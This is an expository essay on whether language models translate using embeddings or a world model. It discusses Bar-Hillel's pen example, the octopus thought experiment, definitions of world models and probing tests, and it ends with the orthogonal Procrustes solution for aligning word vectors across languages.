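# Does translation by language models need a world model, or are embeddings enough?

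## Embeddings, world models and the question about translation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Such models are good at translation, and can usually turn an English sentence into good French. Researchers disagree about what inside the network makes this possible. Some credit embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear together. Others credit a world model, which is an internal representation of the people, things and events that a sentence is about.

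The debate extends beyond translation, and Mitchell describes its two camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network learns a compressed representation of the world behind the text by learning to predict the next word. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and others attribute these systems' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Translation narrows the debate to something people can check, since a bilingual reader can see whether a French translation is right and can often name the fact that a word choice depends on.

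The question "embeddings or a world model?", as usually put, has no clear answer because both terms are ambiguous. "Embedding" can mean the single vector that a word keeps in every sentence, or any vector that the network computes between input and output. In the second sense, any world model the network had would itself consist of embeddings, so "embeddings are enough" is true of every possible neural translator and rules nothing out. "World model" can mean anything from a graph of related concepts to a working simulation of physics, so two people can hold the same view of the same network and think that they disagree.

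### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a many-dimensional space.

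The idea that such a vector might capture something of a word's meaning goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in the 1950s that one can infer what a word means from the contexts in which it occurs. Word2vec, a method from 2013, applies this idea by training a small network to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. The numbers the network learns for each word become that word's vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, so "age" lies near "epoch" and far from "coffee". Differences between vectors also carry information. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Word2vec and related methods such as GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector that is the same in every sentence.

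Fixed word vectors are a handicap in translation. English "bank" can mean a financial institution, in French *banque*, or the side of a river, *rive*, but its static embedding is a single point that blends both uses. If a program maps that point into the French space and picks the nearest French word, "bank" gets the same translation everywhere, probably *banque* in most collections of text, even when it means the side of a river. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give similar examples from Spanish: the animal bat is a *murciélago* and the baseball bat a *bate*, while the fish called bass is *lubina* and the instrument *bajo*. They also point out that word2vec often puts a word right beside its opposite, such as "up" beside "down", so a system that translates by nearest neighbour could choose the opposite of the right word. Averaging the word vectors in a phrase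 also loses word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" get the same vector.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, starts with one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token within its reach and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those tokens' vectors. At the word "it", for example, a head may draw mostly on the noun that "it" refers to. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state or contextual embedding, and it depends on the surrounding text. Teaching slides from Stanford University plot a separate point for "bank" in each sentence that contains it. Its vector in "We had a picnic on the grassy river bank"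 therefore differs from its vector in "I went to the bank and withdrew some cash", and later layers can use this difference to translate the word into French differently in each sentence.

After the last layer, the network turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, start out random. During training, a program runs the network on existing text, compares its prediction after, for example, "The cat is on the" with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions of steps. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A translation is a likely continuation of a prompt that contains an English sentence and a request to translate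 it into French.

In left-to-right models like these, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. In the sentence about cash, the clue comes after "bank", so the hidden state at "bank" can't reflect it. The model has to settle on *banque* later, at the positions where it produces the French, because heads there can draw on the whole English sentence. The meaning of a word in such a model is therefore not necessarily found at that word's position.

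### Three accounts of what does the work

A hidden state can distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank without representing a river. In *Language Models as World Models*, a talk on what language models learn, Andreas distinguishes between whether they represent what a text means and whether they also represent the world it describes. With the possibility that static vectors suffice, this gives three accounts to test.

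According to the static-vector account, translation relies on static embeddings and a simple map between languages, such as a rotation that aligns English word vectors with French ones. If this is right, the map should produce a usable dictionary, and "bank" should be translated the same way in every sentence. A model that correctly chooses between *banque* and *rive* depending on the sentence does more than the account allows. This is a serious problem for the account as a full explanation of how current models translate. The open question is how much word vectors can do alone and how much the rest of the network has to add.

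According to the contextual-meaning account, language models translate using hidden states that encode what words mean in context, largely independently of language, without modelling the situation described. If so, a model's state for the riverside "bank" should resemble its state for French *rive* more than its state for the "bank" that holds deposits, and a researcher who transplants the riverside state into another run should be able to make the model produce *rive* there. The account would be weakened if hidden states were specific to English or French at every layer, and the routes from English to French and from English to German shared nothing. It would also be weakened if translations of unfamiliar sentences reliably depended on facts that aren't part of any single word's meaning.

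The world-model account addresses such facts. It holds that translation depends on hidden states that correspond to the situation the text describes, including who is there, where they are and what has happened to whom. Millière and Buckner use a sentence for another purpose that also illustrates this dependence: "She left the company in a strong position." The French translation of "left" should be *laissé* if the company was in a strong position and *quitté* if she was. Adding "The company was rich and she was broke" before the sentence therefore favors *laissé*, while adding "She was rich and the company was broke" favors *quitté*, even though both additions contain exactly the same words with the same meanings. If the world-model account is right, researchers should find hidden states that record who was rich, and altering those states should change the verb. It would count against the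 account if translations stayed correct after researchers erased the record of the situation, or if models that translate ordinary prose well could only guess when the correct translation depends solely on the situation.

A correct verb here would not settle the question by itself. A defender of the contextual-meaning account can reply that "left" has two senses and that the network picks one by a shortcut, such as which noun is closest to "rich". That may be true of a given model. Finding out requires either varying the sentences until the shortcut would give the wrong verb or examining the network's internal computations.

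The richer accounts also include the simpler ones. A network with a model of the situation would still contain contextual meanings and would still start from one fixed vector per token. Finding these simpler representations in a network is therefore not evidence against a world model. Ruling one out would require showing that the network doesn't have a world model or doesn't use it. Whether translation needs a world model may also depend on the sentence. For example, "The cat is black" takes very little understanding to translate.

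Millière and Buckner divide semantic competence into an inferential part, which rests on relations between words, and a referential part, which connects words to things. They list translation under the inferential part, with paraphrase and finding synonyms. Tenenbaum (2026) counts world modelling among the capabilities outside language that thinking has to combine with facility in language. If translation needs only linguistic ability, the world-model account starts at a disadvantage before any experiment. But this classification describes the typical case. Translating the sentence about the company seems to require some grasp of who had the money, as well as knowledge of English and French.

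### What counts as a world model

Millière and Buckner complain that the notion of a world model is often vague, and two papers from 2026 define it precisely but very differently. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a tuple (S, A, T, ρ₀), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, T is a function that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) for every state and action, and ρ₀ is a distribution over starting states. Every language model that generates text token by token meets this definition if the states are strings of tokens, an action is the choice of the next token, and T appends that token to the string. The "world" is then only a growing string of text, so meeting the definition doesn't imply that the model represents anything about banks or rivers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a compressed model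 of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, and the model must be able to handle data from every kind of perception. A translator that takes in only text fails this requirement, whatever happens inside it. Neither definition therefore requires an experiment to determine whether a text-only language model has a world model.

A scale that Mitchell takes from Andreas is more useful. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. The next is a map, such as a chart of the solar system that shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell compares spaces of word vectors to maps, thinks that keeping track of who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, and sees little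 evidence of simulators inside language models. Most of the argument about translation is over whether it needs a map or an orrery. A translator seldom needs to work out the effects of hypothetical changes, but may well need to keep track of who has what by the end of a paragraph.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, defines a world model broadly enough to include maps: it is anything that can be represented as a graph over concepts, if the graph has broad coverage and people can interpret at least some of its relations. Coverage has no sharp threshold, but a graph that supports only a few inferences is not a world model, just as a list with two entries, dog–*Hund* and cat–*Katze*, is not an English–German dictionary. Interpretable relations include "is a kind of", distance in space and distance in time. The definition is motivated by inference, since a system needs the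 link between cars and vehicles to conclude from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. WordNet, a hand-built database that links word senses by relations such as "a dog is a kind of mammal", therefore counts as a world model. The vector space of a neural network can count as one too. Researchers can extract bilingual dictionaries from such spaces, and Søgaard takes this as a sign that the spaces reflect more than relations between words.

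On this definition, a good enough set of static embeddings is already a world model, so the original question no longer arises. The definition is legitimate, but it leaves out something the translation debate is about. A graph over concepts holds general knowledge, such as that rivers have banks and companies can go broke, but not facts specific to a text, such as which company in a paragraph has the money.

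Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the state of the world instead. They call the world W. Something or someone observes it and produces input data X; the function α stands for that whole process, which for a translator includes a person writing an English sentence. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into hidden states Z, and the remaining part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. The world model M is a simplified state of the world. Two more functions lead to it: φ₁ goes there straight from the world, and g reads it off the hidden states. The network contains the world model M if

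φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the small circle means "apply the right-hand function first". In words, there are two routes from the world to the simplified description, and they have to arrive at the same place. Take two people who meet beside a river. The direct route is to look at them and note "by the water". On the long route somebody writes "They met on the bank at low tide", the network processes the sentence up to some layer, and g reads "by the water" from the hidden states.

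The equation is informative only if φ₁ and g are simple. With no limit on g, a researcher could choose a function that does all the interpreting and then credit the network with the result. Usually g is linear, which makes it a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers call such a function a probe when they train it to predict a property from hidden states. Where the world has no tidy mathematical form, Li and colleagues accept as φ₁ a description that a person can readily understand, a standard they admit is somewhat vague. The equation needs to hold only approximately, so a network can satisfy it in part and do the rest by rules of thumb. It can also hold for only some kinds of text. Li and colleagues call this a local world model and suspect it is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

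Like Søgaard, they do not require simulation. They also do not infer a world model from good performance, because a program could perfectly predict every next board state in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine reported a less artificial case, a language model that Harvard and MIT researchers had trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, yet it had no coherent map of the streets, and its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. Translating into fluent and accurate French is also good performance, and does not by itself show that a model has a world model.

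### Learned, causal and emergent

The equation alone counts too many things as world models, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" if no function of the same simple kind could have read it directly off the input, meaning there is no simple function h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁. They use word vectors as a warning example, because plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear version of the word2vec directions that separate male from female or lead from a country to its capital. Suppose a model is translating a sentence about Lyon, and a probe recovers the city's latitude from the hidden states. The static embedding of "Lyon" may contain the latitude too, so careful studies run the same probe on static embeddings as a control. The sentence about the rich company and the broke employee is a harder test. Both versions contain the same words,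 so their static vectors have the same sum, and no function of that sum can determine who was rich. If a probe on the hidden states can, across sentences of many shapes, the network has computed something that the sum doesn't contain.

The model may compute this result without using it. Later layers may draw on one part of the hidden state and ignore the part that contains the world model, and with vectors this long, there will often be some linear function that extracts some fact. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. Let A be that aspect, here the choice between *laissé* and *quitté*. Let h now be the function that extracts A from the output, and φ₂ a function from the world model to A. The condition is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, which means that the simplified state of the world alone is enough to predict the verb.

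On ordinary sentences that equation could hold by correlation alone, so the real test is to change the hidden states by hand. The three authors' example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to continue Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing the unit at zero made the continuations negative, and fixing it at one made them positive. For the translator, one would leave the English unchanged, overwrite the hidden states so that they represent the company as broke instead of rich, and see whether *laissé* changes to *quitté*. A stronger condition, "causally complete", requires the world model to determine the entire output, which they think unlikely in a system like ChatGPT. From here on, "world model" with no author attached means what these tests check for, an internal representation that maps simply onto states of the world and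 that the model's output depends on.

The remaining condition, that the world model be "emergent", is the hardest to meet in translation. A world model is emergent if no simple function could read it off the output, meaning there is no simple h from Y to M with h ∘ f₂ = g. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that labels the sentiment of a text. Sentiment will appear in its hidden states because the task almost forces it to. Translation is an extreme case of this, since the French sentence has to mean what the English sentence means. If the English mentions a black cat, so will the French, and the hidden states have to carry both the cat and its colour. Similarly, a model that translates "bank" as *rive* in one place and *banque* in another must represent the difference internally, so a probe that detects it halfway up the network confirms little more than that the translation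 was correct.

That applies to evidence for the contextual-meaning account as much as to evidence for the world-model account. But translation does not determine how a network represents meaning. A network could use a separate mechanism for each pair of languages, so finding one representation that serves several languages would be informative. Translation also does not require the network to represent facts that neither the source text nor the translation states.

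Those unstated facts could provide evidence for a world model. English has one word for "you", but French makes the translator choose between familiar *tu* and formal *vous*. The choice depends on who is speaking to whom, and *vous* alone does not reveal whether the speakers are a patient and a doctor or a defendant and a judge. If a probe could read that relation from the hidden states, and if editing those states to turn strangers into old friends changed *vous* to *tu* along with the verb endings, the representation would be both emergent and causal. The test sentences would have to show the relation only through what the people do and say. If the English included the word "Doctor", a simple function of the input would do as well as the probe, and *docteur* would reveal the relation in the French.

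## Arguments about what translation requires

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about what a translator has to know and whether text alone could teach it. One can ask these questions without examining any network. Several of their arguments are sound but prove less than people often think.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to earn a living from research on machine translation, and he came to think that its main goal was out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, rests his case on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Here "pen" means a playpen, in French *parc*, and not a writing pen, *stylo*. The argument runs as follows:

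1. To translate the sentence correctly, a translator must choose between the two senses of "pen".
2. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen.
3. People know an unlimited number of such facts, so a machine that matched them would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
4. No machine will have one in the foreseeable future.
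5. Therefore fully automatic translation of human quality is out of reach for the foreseeable future.

Bar-Hillel's claim about machines has held up least well. He called the idea of supplying a translation machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", but language models now train on encyclopedias and much other text. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, reports that Anthropic's model Claude took "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", to mean a playpen or animal pen, since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The post adds that Bar-Hillel's article was presumably in Claude's training data, so the answer may only repeat existing discussion of the example.

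The claim about readers matters more here, because it is the one that might require a world model. It is a convincing account of how people read the story. But a program that only counted neighbouring words might well choose *parc* correctly without any information about size, because "toy" and "Little John" tend to appear in text about playpens.

Bar-Hillel was arguing against just this kind of method. In an influential 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. Two sentences he mentions in a parenthesis, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", support him better than the famous story does. They contain the same words, so a method that ignores word order can't get both right. A program that chooses *plume*,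 a pen for writing, because an inkstand is nearby gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

Language models do take word order into account, and word order in ordinary text carries a lot of information about the world. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father", though both are grammatical. A model could likewise learn from text which things go inside which. There may be no answer to whether that is knowledge of words or of the world. *Five Generations of MT*, a chapter on machine translation, observes that one person will call it part of the meaning of "canoe" that canoes go in rivers, while another will call it a fact about the world, and that there is probably no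 clear philosophical distinction between the two.

Another of Bar-Hillel's remarks gives the best reason to expect more than stored word patterns. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. There are infinitely many such facts, and people infer them when needed instead of storing them. Similarly, there are 499,500 pairs to compare among 1,000 kinds of object, but knowing the typical size of each kind is enough to work out every size comparison. If a model compares sizes correctly even for pairs that never occur together in its training text, it has probably learned something like a list of those 1,000 sizes, which would be a representation that maps simply onto the world. But this would still be general knowledge about kinds of things, which even static embeddings might contain. The sentence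 adds only one fact about John's room, that the box is in the pen, and it states that fact outright.

Bar-Hillel also limited his claim in ways that later retellings tend to omit. He held that choosing the sense of "pen" is a stage before "translation proper", and that the choice would not arise if the target language had one word for both senses. He did not know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole article might contain none. He concluded that a translation service would need a human editor as long as such sentences sometimes occur.

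### The octopus and the meaning of "meaning"

Bar-Hillel assumed that machines would lack certain facts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a more general claim, that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because a text corpus contains the forms but not the things they are about.

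In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on land exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to take the place of one of the speakers. The other speaker then asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about a bear. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has seen only the words.

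The argument thus contains a claim about learning and a prediction about performance, which have different implications for translation. Suppose that the octopus also taps a French cable and finds some messages that appear in both languages. To translate "coconut", it has to connect the word with *noix de coco*, and both are forms. The translators used their knowledge of what coconuts are to pair these forms, but the octopus only has to learn the pairing. One can therefore accept all of Bender and Koller's claims about meaning and still expect a system trained on text to translate well.

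The prediction is a more serious challenge. The catapult question is hard because the answer depends on how objects behave, and the sentence about the inkstand in the pen is hard to translate for the same reason. If models learn nothing from form about how objects behave, translation models trained on text should do no better than chance when the right word depends on that behavior. Test sentences can settle whether this is true.

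Some published replies criticize the thought experiment itself. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept and experience of communication, so it is a poor stand-in for a system that starts from nothing. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) compares the octopus test with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and finds similar drawbacks in both. These replies weaken the octopus as a test of understanding, but they do not explain how a system could connect text to the things it refers to.

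*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the octopus could represent the islanders' words as vectors, find a transformation that lines these up with vectors computed from images, and so produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) also argues that vectors suit this purpose, because they can combine information from text with information from images or video. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that an octopus with image vectors is no longer learning from form alone. But the alignment could work only if the word vectors already had a structure similar to that of the image vectors, and they would have got that structure from text.

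### Søgaard's argument from dictionaries

Søgaard builds his case on such similarities. He sorts positions in the debate by whether their proponents think language models have only inferential semantics, both inferential and referential semantics, or neither. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference to things |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
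| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles that of the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because of the words' history among speakers |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in models further trained on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and history |

Søgaard puts Bender and Koller under "all syntax", but suspects that people who hold this view would settle for "inference only" if pressed, because models are too small to memorise all their training text and still handle new sentences, so they must be doing some inference. He rejects "chatbots only" by imagining a model already so good at conversation that the extra training changes none of its parameters. The chatbot and the original model are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer to anything.

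His argument against "inference only" depends on translation:

1. If models learned only syntax and relations between words, no one could extract a bilingual dictionary from their vectors without example translations.
2. Researchers do extract such dictionaries.
3. Therefore models learn more than syntax and relations between words.

The argument is valid, and its second premise holds for at least some pairs of languages, but its first premise is doubtful. English speakers use "dog" near "bark", "leash" and "cat", and German speakers use *Hund* near *bellen*, *Leine* and *Katze*. If the whole network of such relations has a similar shape in both languages, a program can match the two networks to build a dictionary. It needs only relations between words, which "inference only" already includes. A program could even pair "dragon" with *Drache*, though dragons do not exist, because both words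 are used near words for fire, knights and treasure.

Søgaard can reply that the two networks have similar shapes because both reflect one world, in which English and German speakers deal with the same dogs. He points out that researchers have also matched word vectors with those of computer vision models, which learn from images and never processed text. Similar patterns of word use can't explain that match so easily. The match is better evidence than the dictionaries are, and it suggests that word vectors carry information about how things resemble each other. However, carrying information is weaker than referring, since tree rings carry information about past rainfall without referring to it.

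Søgaard distinguishes weak from strong reference. A model's words refer weakly if its vectors correspond to some other representation of the world, such as the vectors of a vision model, and strongly if they correspond to the world itself. He claims to have evidence only for weak reference. This distinction makes his first premise true, but mostly by definition. If correspondence to another representation is enough for weak reference, then a successful alignment between English and German vectors already counts, and extracting a dictionary is enough to refute "inference only".

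An older objection is that structural similarity is easy to find. Max Newman argued in 1928, against Bertrand Russell, that almost any collection of things has some relation that gives it a required structure. Søgaard answers that nobody can choose the relation here, because the angle between two vectors determines how close they are. That seems right. He also requires that the network itself use the similarity, and cites findings that models whose structure more closely resembles that of other languages or of knowledge bases do better on other tasks.

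Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little reason to prefer one account of translation over another. Dictionary extraction works on word embeddings, so whatever it proves about reference is already true of static vectors. An outside program also does the aligning, and its success in matching two sets of vectors does not show that a translating network relies on the same correspondence.

### Reference from a word's history

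Reference may not depend on anything inside the model. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) starts with a student called Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would refer to nobody. Luke differs from the ants in belonging to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

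They also draw support from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth with a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even if speakers on both planets know no chemistry and hold the same beliefs.

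Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's inputs are forms with a history of use, so the argument that its words don't refer because its inputs are bare forms has a false premise. This history may fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the sense that reference requires, and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as others do.

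If they are right, a language model can refer to something without having a world model. It could refer to Peano with hardly any information about him, as Luke does. Twin Earth shows that reference in this sense also can't explain how a model translates. Suppose one model is trained on English and French texts from Earth, and an identical one on the matching texts from Twin Earth. The texts are the same string for string, so the trained models will be the same too. Both will translate "water" as *eau*. The word refers to a different liquid in each model, but this doesn't affect what either model does.

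Søgaard objects that history alone is too permissive a standard. Two models could read the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it links slamming with doors and the other because of an accidental link between Benny and doors. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand more. It would also translate better, because it could handle sentences about other people slamming doors. Whatever determines what words refer to, the difference between a good translator and a bad one must lie inside the network.

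Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a case closer to translation, the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where the last word could mean the fruit or the bird. They argue that one can tell which it means without appealing to a speaker's intentions, because the contextual embeddings of an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. French uses *kiwi* for both, so a translator into French can translate the word without deciding which is meant. Bar-Hillel made the same point about a language with one word for both kinds of pen.

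### Translation without parallel text

A mathematical theory by Goldwasser and colleagues gives a more exact idea of where knowledge of the world might enter into translation. With sperm whales in mind, they ask when a system could learn to translate without parallel text (texts paired with their translations). They define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in English and whale would give.

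The learner has m texts in the source language, x₁ to xₘ, and a family of candidate translators. Each candidate f turns every source text into a different English text. The learner also has a prior, ρ, which assigns every English text a number for how plausible it is as a translation. It picks the candidate whose translations are jointly most plausible, which means the one that maximises

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

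The prior could be a language model with a suitable prompt. GPT-3 gives "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence becomes more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger sentence.

A wrong translator might always translate the whale word for "reef" as "ocean basin". Each sentence could sound fine by itself, but eventually a whale will mention all the sea turtles it saw there, and sea turtles don't live at the bottom of the ocean. GPT-3 gives a short text with this error a probability of about 10⁻²⁵, compared with 10⁻²² for one set at a reef throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such errors to add up over enough texts until only translators close to the correct one remain plausible.

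They prove this for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence reports a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Their example has four English sentences (sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, herring eat mysidacea) and three Welsh ones (*bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog*, *bwytaodd siarc eog*). *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English. Apart from *bwytaodd*, only *eog* occurs with *siarc*, so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

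For randomly generated languages of this kind, with at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the learner gets wrong is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things English has words for, r is the number the source language has words for, and d is the average number of relations per thing. The agreement α runs from 0, where the two languages' facts are unrelated, to 1, where they match on everything both cover. More source text shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks if the languages agree more or if each thing has more relations. A language with more relations per thing is therefore easier to translate, because a wrong guess about one word contradicts more sentences.

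The other kind of language has no structure. All the two languages have in common is that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both. The error is then at most a constant times ln|Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is the number of possible source texts, and α is now the fraction of texts ruled out as nonsense. The amount of source text needed grows with the length of the description that singles out one translator, much as it would if the learner had the correct translations.

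Goldwasser and colleagues do not present either model of language as realistic. Their experiments use synthetic data, and those on relations use at most ten words. The theorems show only that the data contain enough information to find a good translator, and finding it might take an impractical amount of computation.

The Welsh example illustrates the objection to Søgaard's premise. Nobody showed the learner a shark. Patterns among words were enough, but only because the same facts about who eats whom shaped the sentences in both languages. If α is zero, the method has no information to use. The prior has to contain those facts, so it is knowledge of the world in any ordinary sense. It need not be a world model, because the theorems depend only on the numbers that ρ assigns to texts, and in principle an enormous table of texts and numbers could supply them.

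The translator does not need to contain what the prior contains, either. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that a translator need not know that calves nurse from their mothers, whereas a system that writes realistic text must. The prior helps select a translator and could then be discarded. This division works well where every word has one translation, as in the model with sharks and salmon. It works less well for "pen", because the right French word depends on the text, so the translator itself needs the facts about size or a substitute for them. In a language model that translates on request, one network serves as both prior and translator, so nobody can tell from its design which knowledge it uses for each role.

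### Needing knowledge and using a world model

Like many people today who draw on Bar-Hillel, The Universe of Discourse concludes that Claude probably has something like a model of a large part of the world, because Claude speaks coherently and coherent speech plausibly requires such a model. Its author grants that coherent speech may turn out not to require one. The inference is a reasonable guess, but it infers how a particular network performs a task from what the task requires.

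The example of the inkstand in the pen is good evidence that some sentences cannot be translated without knowledge of the world. It does not show whether that knowledge takes the form of word patterns, a list of typical sizes or a representation of the scene. Whether a given language model uses a world model when it translates is a separate question about the model, and correct translations alone do not answer it.

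The test with *laissé* and *quitté* also works on Bar-Hillel's example. If the model relies on size, changing its representation of the toy box so that the box fits inside a writing pen should change the translation of "pen" from *parc* to *stylo*. If the translation stays the same, the model may have based *parc* on the word "toy", even if human readers rely on size.

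## Translating with word vectors alone

The static-vector account is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can build a translator using only static embeddings and a map between languages. Most of this work dates from 2013 to 2020. Its methods are now obsolete for building translators, but it is still the best evidence of what word vectors can do without a deep network on top of them.

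In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) flattened the vectors of the English words "one" to "five" to two dimensions, and did the same for Spanish *uno* to *cinco*. After they rotated the points by hand, the two sets had much the same arrangement, and so did the names of some animals. They attribute this to concepts that all common languages share because they are grounded in the real world. For example, a cat is an animal smaller than a dog whatever language people speak, so the words for cats and dogs turn up in similar contexts across languages.

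The coordinates of English and Spanish word vectors do not match, because training starts from random numbers. Even two runs on the same English text put the axes in different places. Only the distances and angles among words can match. If they do, a single rotation of the English space will bring each word close to its Spanish translation. A modest list of known pairs is enough to work out that rotation, which can then be applied to all the other words.

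Mikolov and colleagues fitted their map on the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, with translations from Google Translate, and tested it on the next 1,000, a task known as bilingual lexicon induction. With vectors from a fairly small collection of text, the nearest Spanish word was correct for 33% of English words, compared with 13% for choosing the word with the most similar spelling. With several billion words of text, the figure rose to 53%, and the correct word was among the five nearest 75% of the time. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% applies only to the roughly half of test words whose mapped vectors landed close to some Spanish word. Accuracy was much lower for Vietnamese, at 10% from English and 24% into English.

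These scores are somewhat too low, since the test counted synonyms as errors. Many of the real errors were close in meaning to the correct word. For *millas*, the method ranked "kilometers" above "miles", and for *imperio* it gave "dictatorship". A method that represents words only by the contexts they appear in should make mistakes like these, because people write about miles and kilometers in nearly the same way.

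### Finding the best rotation

Mikolov and colleagues let the map be any matrix, so it could stretch the space as well as turn it. Later researchers got better results by allowing only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a space and leave all lengths and angles unchanged. If the columns of a matrix X are the English vectors of the known pairs, and the columns of Y are their French partners in the same order, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between each mapped English vector and its French partner.

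This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Multiplying out gives

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. W doesn't change lengths, so it affects only the last term, and the best W is the one that makes the trace largest. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits it into an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers and another orthogonal matrix. Write YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, with σ₁, σ₂ and so on along the diagonal of Σ. Then XYᵀ = VΣUᵀ. A trace stays the same if the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so

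tr(WXYᵀ) = tr(UᵀWVΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …

where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀWV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1. Z is then the identity matrix, and W = UVᵀ.

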